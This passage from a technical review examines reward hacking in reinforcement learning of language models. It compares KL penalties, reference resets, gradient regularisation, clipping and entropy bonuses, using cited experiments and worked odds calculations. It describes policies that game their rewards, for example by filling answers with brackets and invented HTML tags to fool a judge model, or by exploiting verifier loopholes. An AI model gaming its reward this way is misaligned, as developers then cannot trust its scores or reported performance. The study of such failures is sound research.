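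The Codeforces drop could be a sign of hacking, but overfitting and instability are at least as plausible. *ARMOR* documents a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, whose training reward kept rising while its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell. The paper attributes this to overfitting to solution patterns that worked on the training problems. It distinguishes this from classical reward hacking because the same correctness check applied in training and validation. In NVIDIA's run, over-optimisation is likely if the training reward on code was still rising when the validation score fell, and instability is likely if both fell together, but the NVIDIA team discusses only the validation score.

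Timing resets by validation scores also makes the resets look more effective than they are. These scores fluctuate, especially on small sets such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and a score that has just dipped will tend to rise again even without a reset. The validation problems also came from the same benchmarks as the final evaluation, so the timing of interventions was partly fitted to the tests that measured success.

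In any case, the penalty was too weak to prevent a hack that raised the reward. In the earlier example, the fixed anchor needed a β of about 0.15 to keep the correct answer ahead of the hack. NVIDIA's coefficient was 1,500 times smaller, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards usually weakens the penalty further. Resetting the reference could therefore have removed little protection against such hacks.

### Resetting onto a hacked policy

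With a heavier penalty, a reset could do real harm. Take the same example at β = 0.1, where the optimal policy prefers the hack by about 5 to 1. If the developers now copy this policy into the reference and continue with the same reward, the next optimum multiplies the odds by 148 again, to more than 700 to 1. (In general, the optimum after k completed rounds is the one that a fixed reference would give with β/k.)

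Repairing the reward may not undo this. Suppose the developers lower the hack's reward to 1.0, the same as for a correct answer. With the original reference, the optimum returns to 1 hack for every 30 correct answers. With the hacked reference, it stays at 5 hacks for every correct answer, because the penalty preserves the reference's ratio when the rewards are equal. Only a reward that scores the hack well below a correct answer would outweigh the penalty's pull toward the hack.

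Resetting the reference when validation scores fall is risky because it copies the current policy into the reference just after the policy has become worse. A safer rule would copy the checkpoint with the best held-out score, although this helps only if the held-out score can detect the hack. In the *ARMOR* experiments, training resumed with the checkpoint from just before the decline as the reference. Penalties with β up to 0.1 still only delayed the fall in validation accuracy, and β = 1.0 prevented it by stopping the model from improving. Using the initial model as the reference led to rapid deterioration, so an older reference isn't necessarily safer.

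The closest evidence with a gold score comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small chat model in four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps. Before each round, they trained a fresh reward model on new pairs of responses from the latest policy, which a 7-billion-parameter gold model had compared in place of human raters. Some runs started every round from the initial model. Others started from the latest policy, or from a blend of its weights before and after the previous round, and measured KL from that new starting point.

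Restarting from the initial model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Runs that built on earlier policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even though the newer reward models had learned from the policy's latest outputs. NVIDIA's fixed verifiers did not have this advantage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy, because restarting from the initial model discards the hacked weights as well as the hacked reference. It does show that a learned exploit can persist through several rounds of training, a problem that a badly timed reset would make worse.

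### Scheduled and continuous resets

Later recipes depend less on a person monitoring the training curves. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* resets the reference policy every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if KL spikes or validation stalls, which resembles DeepSeek's fixed interval of 400 steps. It no longer clears the optimizer, which suggests that clearing it was not essential. It also limits the log ratio between policy and reference to between −10 and 10 when computing the penalty, so a few tokens that the policy has largely abandoned can no longer produce enormous values. The description gives two different reset targets, "the current best checkpoint" in one passage and the current policy in another, and this is the detail that matters most for reward hacking.

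Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace the jumps with a reference that moves a little at every update:

new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × policy

The formula averages the weights of the policy and the reference. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by roughly 1/(1 − η) updates, or about 100 updates at η = 0.99. A model trained with this moving reference and a more accurate estimate of KL, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model NVIDIA used, reached 53.9% on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. The paper reports no gold score. If the policy began to hack its reward, the moving average would shift toward the hacking policy after a short delay, and developers would have no separate reset at which to check the policy first.

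*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for resets. It constructs a case in which the initial model needs at most about six tries on average to sample the best response to a prompt, yet training makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward rises. This can happen when decent responses gain probability so fast that they crowd out the best one, so the policy hardly ever samples it and learning stalls. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty light enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too light to stop the crowding out. With repeated resets, the penalty can be heavy in each round, and the small improvements accumulate.

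The result supports combining resets with a heavy penalty, which differs from NVIDIA's recipe. It also assumes that the reward is the true goal. If a hack earns the highest reward, it is the "best response" in the theorem, which then guarantees that training will find the hack.

Resets have not kept long runs improving indefinitely. In *BroRL*, a later NVIDIA paper, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the ProRL v2 model beyond 3,000 steps. Its mathematics scores levelled off and then slipped, although the recipe includes periodic resets. Scores improved again when the team raised the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 512, so at that stage too little exploration was probably a bigger obstacle than the KL penalty.

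Long training runs can also be stable without resets. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps with no KL penalty and no resets. Training remained stable, and the model averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.08% for ProRL v2, with about half the compute. The comparison somewhat favours *JustRL*, which trained only on mathematics and allowed longer responses, while NVIDIA spread its training over five task families. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that resets are necessary for stability over thousands of steps. NVIDIA does not always use them either. *Stage 2*, its documentation for another RL recipe, sets the weight of the reference penalty to 0, so resetting the reference policy would have no effect.

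## Reference resets and a gradient penalty compared with a KL penalty

NVIDIA's team did not track a gold score, so their run could not show whether reference resets limit reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tracked one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared four training setups: no penalty, a fixed KL anchor, a KL penalty whose reference they reset on a schedule, and gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in reward and needs no reference policy. On a summarisation task, resets did much better than a fixed anchor. This is surprising because the formula for the optimal policy implies that resets only weaken the anchor.

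### Why resets should weaken protection

Under a fixed anchor, the optimal policy multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(reward / β). A reset makes that policy the new reference, so the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After i completed rounds:

optimal probability = initial probability × exp(i × reward / β) / Z

This is exactly the optimum for a single fixed anchor with coefficient β/i. In the earlier example of a hack and a correct answer, with β = 0.5 and a reset after every round, the odds change as follows:

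| Rounds completed | Equivalent fixed β | Odds of hack to correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 to 1 |

The correct answer stays ahead for three rounds, and the hack overtakes it in the fourth. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same equivalence. Huang and colleagues show that, as the rounds continue, the policy converges to the initial model restricted to the responses that earn the highest reward, which in this example means the hack alone. In the long run, updating the reference therefore amounts to optimising the reward with no penalty, as *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also notes.

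The equivalence holds only if every round reaches its optimum, which real runs rarely do. Each update to the weights also changes the policy's behaviour on many prompts at once. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted certain wrong answers. These earned the same reward as right answers, so the formula predicts that their share of all accepted answers stays at its initial value of about 13%.

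When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty cut that share to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems made the answer less likely. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 restored the initial share and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, training could make that answer more likely, depending on the learning rate. The path of training can therefore change how much a policy hacks, so two methods with the same theoretical optimum may not be equally safe.

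### Summaries scored by a gold model

Ackermann and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset, which pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by people. They labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters and trained a proxy reward model on those labels. They then trained policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families against the proxy and measured how often the gold model rated the policy's summary above the human one.

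| Model | Before RL | Fixed KL anchor | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth, which already scored well with a fixed reference. The results are single values without error bars, so the gain of 8 points is less certain than the two gains of 16.

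The team tuned β separately for each method. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets every 200 steps. Even the smallest β used with resets was 2,000 times NVIDIA's. The effective difference was probably larger, because the team used a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. The experiment therefore tests a heavy penalty with a moving reference, and its results don't apply to NVIDIA's recipe.

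Three comparisons on Pythia 1B test whether resets are merely equivalent to lowering β. In the first, no lower fixed β matched the gold score that resets reached. The second compared a fixed β of 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which the formula treats as equivalent after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. The third kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. This schedule did notably better than a constant β but still fell short of resets.

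If each round converges, the schedule and the resets have the same optimum in every round. But the penalty pulls toward the initial model under the schedule, and toward the policy from the end of the previous round under resets. Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because this pull keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate.

These results go further than those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did no better than early stopping. But the summarisation table doesn't include an unpenalised run stopped at its best checkpoint for comparison.

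Resets made little difference to DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its win rates changed by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. The team suggests this is because DPO has no reward model to exploit. The result fits that explanation, but DPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, including its use of a fixed set of responses.

### Sharp peaks in the reward

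According to Ackermann and colleagues, hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge model may give a wrong answer a high score because of one odd piece of formatting, and a low score if that formatting changes slightly. The two answers are about equally good, so most of the difference in score is the judge's error. If this is right, training should favour flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change its reward.

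They tracked this with three measurements during a run of Pythia 1B with resets. The first was the gradient norm, the steepness of the average reward with respect to the weights. The second was sharpness, the largest drop in reward caused by any of 32 random nudges to the weights. The third was the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the proxy reward model poorly predicts which of two responses from the current policy the gold model prefers.

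The gradient norm jumped at the start of each round while the reward climbed, and fell only after the reward had levelled off. Sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss fell along with it. On this account, a reset works because the next round starts and stays where the reward model is more accurate. If so, each round should continue well after the reward stops rising. In tests of up to 400 steps, longer rounds generally gave better results, but the team chose 200 to limit compute. NVIDIA, in contrast, usually reset when validation scores plateaued or fell.

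The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the gradient norm falls whenever a run converges, whether or not the reward model is accurate there. A better test is to penalise the gradient norm directly and see whether accuracy improves, which the team did with Qwen2.5 0.5B on the summarisation task. Stronger penalties gave a lower Bradley–Terry loss, and strong ones brought it below its initial value, which neither a KL penalty nor resets had done.

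They also prove a bound that links sharpness to the reward model's errors:

excess loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(L × δ))² × P

Here P is the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. L is the most that the true reward can change per unit of distance, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If K is 2, L × δ is 0.5 and P is 0.1, the reward model's loss must exceed the true reward's loss by at least 0.013.

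The bound implies that a reward model with many sharp pairs is inaccurate, but a model with few can still be inaccurate because its errors can be smooth. For example, a judge that adds a little to the score for every extra paragraph has no sharp peaks, but a policy can exploit it by writing ever longer answers.

The step from flat weights to few sharp pairs needs further assumptions. The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space, drawn from a bell curve around the policy's average response, and assumes that the proxy reward varies smoothly there. Text doesn't work like this. The proof also assumes that the true reward changes gradually, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The team acknowledges both problems and relies on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

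### Penalising the gradient directly

Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared gradient norm:

J = average reward − γ × (gradient norm)²

Computing the exact gradient of the second term would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by finite differences. Each update has four steps:

1. Sample responses, score them, and compute the ordinary gradient g of the training loss.
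2. Move the weights temporarily by ε × g, which is a small step toward a higher loss.
3. Compute a second gradient, g′, on the same responses at the shifted weights.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with g + γ × (g′ − g) / ε.

In the reasoning experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001. With these values the last expression reduces to g′, so the optimiser applies the gradient from the shifted weights to the original ones. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an established way to find flat regions in other kinds of training. The method adds little to the running time in RL, because sampling takes up most of it. On the MATH dataset, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the method lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

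Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, use SAM in reasoning RL for another purpose, keeping answers diverse. Ordinary GRPO tends to make common correct solutions more common and rare ones rarer. Their analysis suggests that seeking flat regions slows the growth of this gap. But they count every response that earns full reward as correct. If a rare hack also passes the verifier, the same effect would slow its disappearance, though they don't test this.

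### Instruction following with a learned reward model

For a broader task, Ackermann and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the pairs used to train the reward models, and it also judged each policy's responses against reference responses. The team tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped runs early, using the win rate measured during training. These are the resulting win rates for Qwen2.5 models:

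| Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The large advantage of resets disappeared. They were within a point of the KL penalty for the two smaller models and 3.6 points behind it at 3B. Short runs may be one reason. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval of 200, and early stopping may have ended some runs sooner. If resets help only after a round has continued well past its reward plateau, they had little opportunity to help here.

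The team repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5B model, including the initial fine-tuning and the reward model:

| 1.5B, full repeat | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Second | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Third | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

The averages are 30.4% for the KL penalty, 30.6% for resets and 32.6% for the gradient penalty. Changing the starting model and reward model shifted the results by 10 points or more, much more than the choice of penalty did. The gradient penalty helped most clearly with weaker reward models, while resets did best with the strongest one, where there was less to exploit.

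The KL penalty did better here than in the 2022 study. It beat the unpenalised runs at every size, even though the team stopped those early too, so early stopping alone doesn't seem able to match the penalty on AlpacaFarm.

The gradient penalty leads the AlpacaFarm table at every size, but its summarisation results are less favourable. The main TL;DR comparison omits it. In an appendix that tests details of the method on Pythia 1B, the gradient penalty's best win rate is 58.4%, below both the fixed anchor (62.2%) and resets (78.1%) for the same model. Those tests used one random seed each, and small design changes moved the result by about 9 points, so the ranking against the fixed anchor is uncertain. The 20-point gap to resets is harder to attribute to such variation, and it conflicts with the paper's general claim that gradient regularisation improves on resets.

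### Grade-school mathematics with a judge

The GSM8K experiments are the closest to reasoning RL, and they have a better gold score than another reward model can provide, because each problem has a known numerical answer. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with either a rule that checks the answer or a judge, which was itself a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge saw the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for following the required format. The table gives accuracy on the test set:

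| Penalty | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 0.5B results after training are averages over three seeds, and the 1.5B results are single runs.

Without a penalty, the 1.5B policy became far worse than the model it started from. In the plotted 0.5B run, the judge's score rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policies had learned to fill their responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge gave these responses high scores even though its prompt included the correct answer.

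The KL penalty prevented the collapse at 1.5B. At 0.5B it added only 3.5 points, less than the 3.8-point standard deviation across seeds without a penalty, which is little evidence of a benefit. The 1.5B result contrasts with the sweep by Liu, Yu and colleagues, where gold scores declined at every KL weight up to 0.1. The difference may come from the judge's access to the correct answer, or from the unscaled rewards in this experiment, since GRPO's usual rescaling can weaken the penalty. Nobody has compared training with and without rescaling on the same judge.

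The gradient penalty gave the highest accuracy with the judge at both sizes. With the same method, accuracy was still 15 points higher at 0.5B and 8 points higher at 1.5B when a rule using the answer key, rather than the judge, supplied the reward. The penalty also made a weak judge more useful. With it, the 0.5B policy did as well under the 1.5B judge as under a newer 4B judge without the penalty, and took 84 minutes instead of 88.

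The comparison favours the gradient penalty in two ways. The team didn't tune β or γ for these tasks, so the KL results cover only one weight, and a better-chosen weight might improve them. The team also tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and for the runs without a penalty, and the gradient penalty benefited from the higher one. They don't mention trying both rates for the KL penalty, which ran at the lower one.

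The table also reports accuracy at the end of training rather than at the best checkpoint. The 1.5B policy scored 37.5% before training, more than 35 points above the unpenalised run's final score. The gradient penalty reduced the damage from hacking in these runs, but its lead would be smaller over an unpenalised run stopped at the best checkpoint.

When the rule replaced the judge, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points at 0.5B and made almost no difference at 1.5B. A drop is expected when the penalty holds the policy near a weak initial model and the reward is already sound. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. The team attributes this gain to less hacking, saying that policies without a penalty focused too much on the easy format points. But the reward terms they list give up to 3 points for format and only 2 for a correct answer, so a policy that focused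 mostly on format was following the reward's weighting, and changing the weights would be a more direct fix.

They make a similar claim about MATH, where a 1.5B model reached 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% with no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unpenalised policy got slightly better on the easiest fifth of the test questions and lost about 1 to 2 points on each of the other groups. With the gradient penalty, all five groups improved. The penalty helped, but the decline without it looks more like overfitting than reward hacking, since the reward still measured correct answers. The MATH experiments did not include a KL penalty.

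None of the reasoning experiments used resets, as the appendix lists settings only for the gradient penalty, the KL penalty and no penalty. The main evidence that resets can limit hacking is therefore the summarisation result, which comes from responses of about 100 tokens. The large β that worked there may not suit long reasoning. At β = 0.3, the earlier example of a reasoning trace that had drifted by 80 nats would incur a penalty of 24 points. A reset removes that penalty, but it grows again as the policy drifts from the new reference. The gradient penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on distance from a reference, but the team tested it on reasoning responses of at most 1,024 tokens and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

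### Hacks that are not sharp

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour a region of the proxy reward that is flat but wrong, though they did not see this in their own experiments. In their judge experiment, the gradient norm rose as hacking began, so it might serve as a warning sign, but they note that it would mislead developers if the hack were flat.

Reward hacks can be flat under GRPO. If a policy learns to always use a phrase that earns full marks from the judge on every prompt, every response in a group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. The gradient penalty is then also zero, as it would be for a policy that always answered correctly, so it doesn't favor the correct policy over the hack. The penalty can only slow the approach to such a hack, while some responses still don't use the phrase. In one experiment in *Verifier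 Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO ended near such a point, with the verifier accepting 99.4% of responses when only 2.2% were correct.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently found the same delay followed by collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems with a planted loophole and measured its true reward on problems without the loophole. All runs included a light KL penalty of 0.001.

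| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training problems), the gradient penalty had preserved twice as much true reward as ordinary RL, but after two epochs it had preserved none. Both runs reached nearly the same peak true reward, so a developer who kept the best checkpoint of the ordinary run would have lost almost nothing by leaving out the gradient penalty. The conference listing for the paper by Ackermann and colleagues has an earlier title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the change from "prevents" to "mitigates" fits this result.

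Deng and colleagues tested the gradient penalty as a baseline for their own method and describe their study as preliminary, so they may not have found the penalty's best settings. Their method begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data and records the main directions in which the weights change. During RL, it discards the part of each gradient that lies outside these directions. With this method, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two epochs. The protection may be temporary, because two of the method's three versions began hacking at about step 200, soon after the second epoch ended (at about step 190, judging by the listed batch sizes).

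## Clipping, trust regions and entropy control

Clipping is PPO's own limit on each update, and Gao and colleagues thought it caused less over-optimisation than a KL penalty. Many recipes that have dropped the KL penalty keep clipping, and many of these also control entropy to stop the policy from settling too early on a few responses. Neither method uses information about whether the reward is right, so any protection against reward hacking is indirect and comes from limiting each update or keeping the policy's choices varied.

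### How clipping limits an update

In each training step, the algorithm makes one or more gradient updates on the same batch of responses. The ratio for a token is its probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and ε is often 0.2. With that value, if a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, and the token's gradient drops to zero. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the ratio falls below 0.8. This range is a rough trust region, the neighbourhood of the previous policy in which the batch is still a reliable guide.

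Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio beyond the clipping range, but the ratio can still end up there. One large update can move it from 1.1 to 1.4, and updates meant for other tokens can also shift it because all tokens share the same weights. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, every ratio equals 1 when it computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect.

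The next step starts with a new batch, and every ratio returns to 1. Suppose a hack depends on one token with an initial probability of 0.01 and always earns an above-average reward. If the token's probability grows by at most a factor of 1.2 per step, it can reach 0.012 after one step, 0.06 after ten and about 0.38 after 20, which is 1% of NVIDIA's 2,000-step run. A fixed KL anchor would still compare the token's probability with its initial value, a 38-fold increase, while clipping only takes the latest factor of 1.2 into account. Clipping therefore resembles resetting the reference at every step, in that it limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. Slower drift gives developers more checkpoints to choose from before a hack becomes common.

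### Wider upper bounds and entropy ratios

A symmetric clipping range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, holds back rare tokens more than common ones. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching a ratio of 1.2, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002 per round. DAPO therefore uses a rule called clip-higher, which raises the upper bound to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. Rare tokens can then grow faster, which slows entropy collapse. But the rule helps rare reward hacks as much as rare useful reasoning. A token at 0.01 would need 15 rounds instead of 20 to reach 0.38, and only 11 with the upper bound of 1.4 that NVIDIA used.

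Clipping also applies only to sampled tokens. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible tokens, whose probabilities change from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the batch contains the first token, its ratio is 0.96, well within the clipping range. Yet 11% of the probability has moved to tokens that previously had none, and the entropy has risen from 0.42 to 0.67.

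Their method, ERC, compares the entropy of the whole distribution at each position with its value under the previous policy. It discards a token's gradient unless the ratio of the two is between 0.95 and 1.05. In the example the ratio is about 1.6, so ERC would discard the gradient. The team added this rule to DAPO's ordinary clipping and trained two models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on mathematics problems with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

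| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 46.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO | 50.3 | 61.4 |
| DAPO | 53.4 | 65.3 |
| DAPO with ERC | 55.1 | 66.2 |

ERC discarded the gradients of about 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for ordinary clipping, and made entropy and gradient size fluctuate less. Most of the discarded tokens were at positions where the policy was already nearly certain, such as mathematical symbols. Words such as "wait" and "therefore", which often mark a turn in the reasoning, usually kept their gradients. Adding ERC to GPPO, a variant that keeps some gradient outside the clipping range, raised the 7B model's score from 64.1 to 66.3. On AIME problems, ERC did better than either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, although that penalty measured distance from the previous policy rather than the initial model.

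All of this evidence comes from benchmark scores. The training problems had answers that a rule could check, which left little to exploit, and Su and colleagues did not compare the training reward with a separate gold score. The limit also resets each round, as with ordinary clipping, so a 5% fall in entropy per round would halve it in about 14 rounds.

### Clipping with coin-flip rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested clipping with a reward that gave each response 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. They wanted to explain a strange result from Shao and colleagues (2025), who had trained Qwen2.5-Math models on random rewards and reported large gains on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

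The two main explanations were clipping and contamination. Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, which lets common tokens gain more probability per round than rare ones and so might amplify the answers the model already favoured. Other researchers suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before RL. In that case, even a random push toward familiar answers could bring out memorised solutions.

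Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for about 300 steps with no KL penalty and 16 responses per prompt. Some runs used clipping with ε = 0.2 and others used none. Accuracy on MATH500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping can't have produced the gains. When the team lowered ε to 0.15 or 0.1, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% at either setting.

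The team also calculated that, with their settings, the correction from clipping is on average at most about a seventeenth of the size of the unclipped term, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. This comparison is weaker evidence than the runs. Coin-flip advantages average zero, so the large term mostly cancels out over many batches, while a small correction that is always in the same direction can accumulate.

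Something like this seems to have happened to entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Entropy probably fell because rare tokens reach the upper bound first, so clipping cuts off more of their gains. Without clipping, whether entropy rises or falls depends on how lopsided the policy already is. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues show that a small update lowers entropy on average when the likelier option's probability is below about 0.82 and raises it above that. When they sampled answers to 500 training questions, the 7B model was lopsided enough on 358 of them for entropy to rise.

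Lower entropy did not reliably improve accuracy. The team repeated the clipped runs on harder training problems from past AIME competitions. The 7B model's accuracy fluctuated, and in one run it declined as entropy fell. Without clipping, entropy rose on the same problems, while accuracy improved in some runs and declined in others. Lowering entropy concentrates probability on the model's most likely answers, which helps when those answers are usually right but can entrench mistakes when they are usually wrong.

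Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models gained more from random rewards. These are MATH500 averages over six runs:

| Model | Clipping | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | 48% | 49% ± 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 64% | 70% ± 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 66% | 74% ± 3 |

To explain the pattern, they calculate how much of the push toward correct answers is lost when a coin flip sets each reward. If n of 16 responses are correct, the expected loss is n × (16 − n) / 16, which is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or only 2 are. In every case, the loss equals the entire push that an accurate reward would have given, so on average the coin flips do not favour correct answers at all. The calculation can explain why training is noisiest when about half the answers are correct, but not why strong models improve.

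It is also unclear how much contamination contributed to the gains. Chen and colleagues argue that it can't account for them, because the Llama model improved while the smaller Qwen model, which may be contaminated, barely did. But their main text says that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH500, while their appendix lists Llama as uncontaminated. If the main text is right, memorisation could still explain the Llama result. The team chose training problems from sources not in Qwen2.5-Math's published list of training data. That makes contaminated training problems less likely, but it doesn't show that the model had never seen the test.

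Clipping did help with stability. Without it, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply, which did not happen in the clipped runs.

A policy can't exploit a coin-flip reward, because no response earns more than another on average. The experiment therefore shows that when the reward is uninformative, clipping keeps training stable while shifting more probability to the responses the policy already favored. A real hack would be harder to contain because it earns extra reward every time, so successive updates push in the same direction and the 20-round calculation applies. The results are also a reason for caution about benchmark scores elsewhere in this literature, since a model can gain 6 or 8 points on a popular test from a reward unrelated to its answers.

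### Entropy bonuses and entropy targets

Developers can also act on entropy directly by adding it to the objective:

J = average reward + α × entropy

If the entropy is that of whole responses, the optimal policy is

optimal probability = exp(reward / α) / Z

This is the formula for the KL penalty without the reference probability. In the earlier example, a KL penalty with β = 0.5 kept the correct answer much more likely than the hack. An entropy bonus with α = 0.5 makes the hack 2.7 times as likely as the correct answer, and no value of α makes the correct answer more likely than the hack. If both earn the same reward, the entropy bonus moves them toward equal probability instead of preserving their initial ratio. Real runs use a small bonus on each token and stop well before this optimum, but the bonus still does not favor the initial model's behavior.

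A suitable α is also hard to find. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained R1-distilled models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the same kind of models that Su and colleagues trained. In one set of 7B runs, entropy still fell toward zero at α = 0.0001. At 0.0005 and every higher value they tried, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. The effect also depended on the training data. With α = 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose on another.

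To solve this, they adjusted α during training. After each step, they raised it by 0.005 if entropy was below a target of 0.2 and lowered it by 0.005 if entropy was above. The bonus applied only while entropy was at or below the target, so the target acted as a floor. They tested this in a run with four updates per batch, a setting where entropy had collapsed quickly. The adaptive bonus prevented the collapse and raised the average score on AIME and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

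Entropy remained unstable in that run, however, and the team advises against the method when there are many updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus makes many unintended tokens more likely because it covers the whole vocabulary. One would expect this from an objective with no reference probability to favour sensible tokens.

With one update per batch, entropy also declined slowly without an entropy bonus, and the 7B model reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps, close to the released version's 70.2%. With two or four updates, entropy collapsed early and final scores were worse. He, Liu and colleagues attribute this to stale data, since the later updates use responses from a policy that has already changed. Clipping may also contribute, because it has an effect only when there is more than one update per batch. Raising the upper clipping bound slowed the collapse, which fits this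 explanation and the coin-flip results, but the ablations don't separate the effect of clipping from that of stale data.

Sampling temperature also affected training. At 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning then stalled. A temperature of 1.0 gave lower test accuracy at first but larger gains later. NVIDIA used 1.2.

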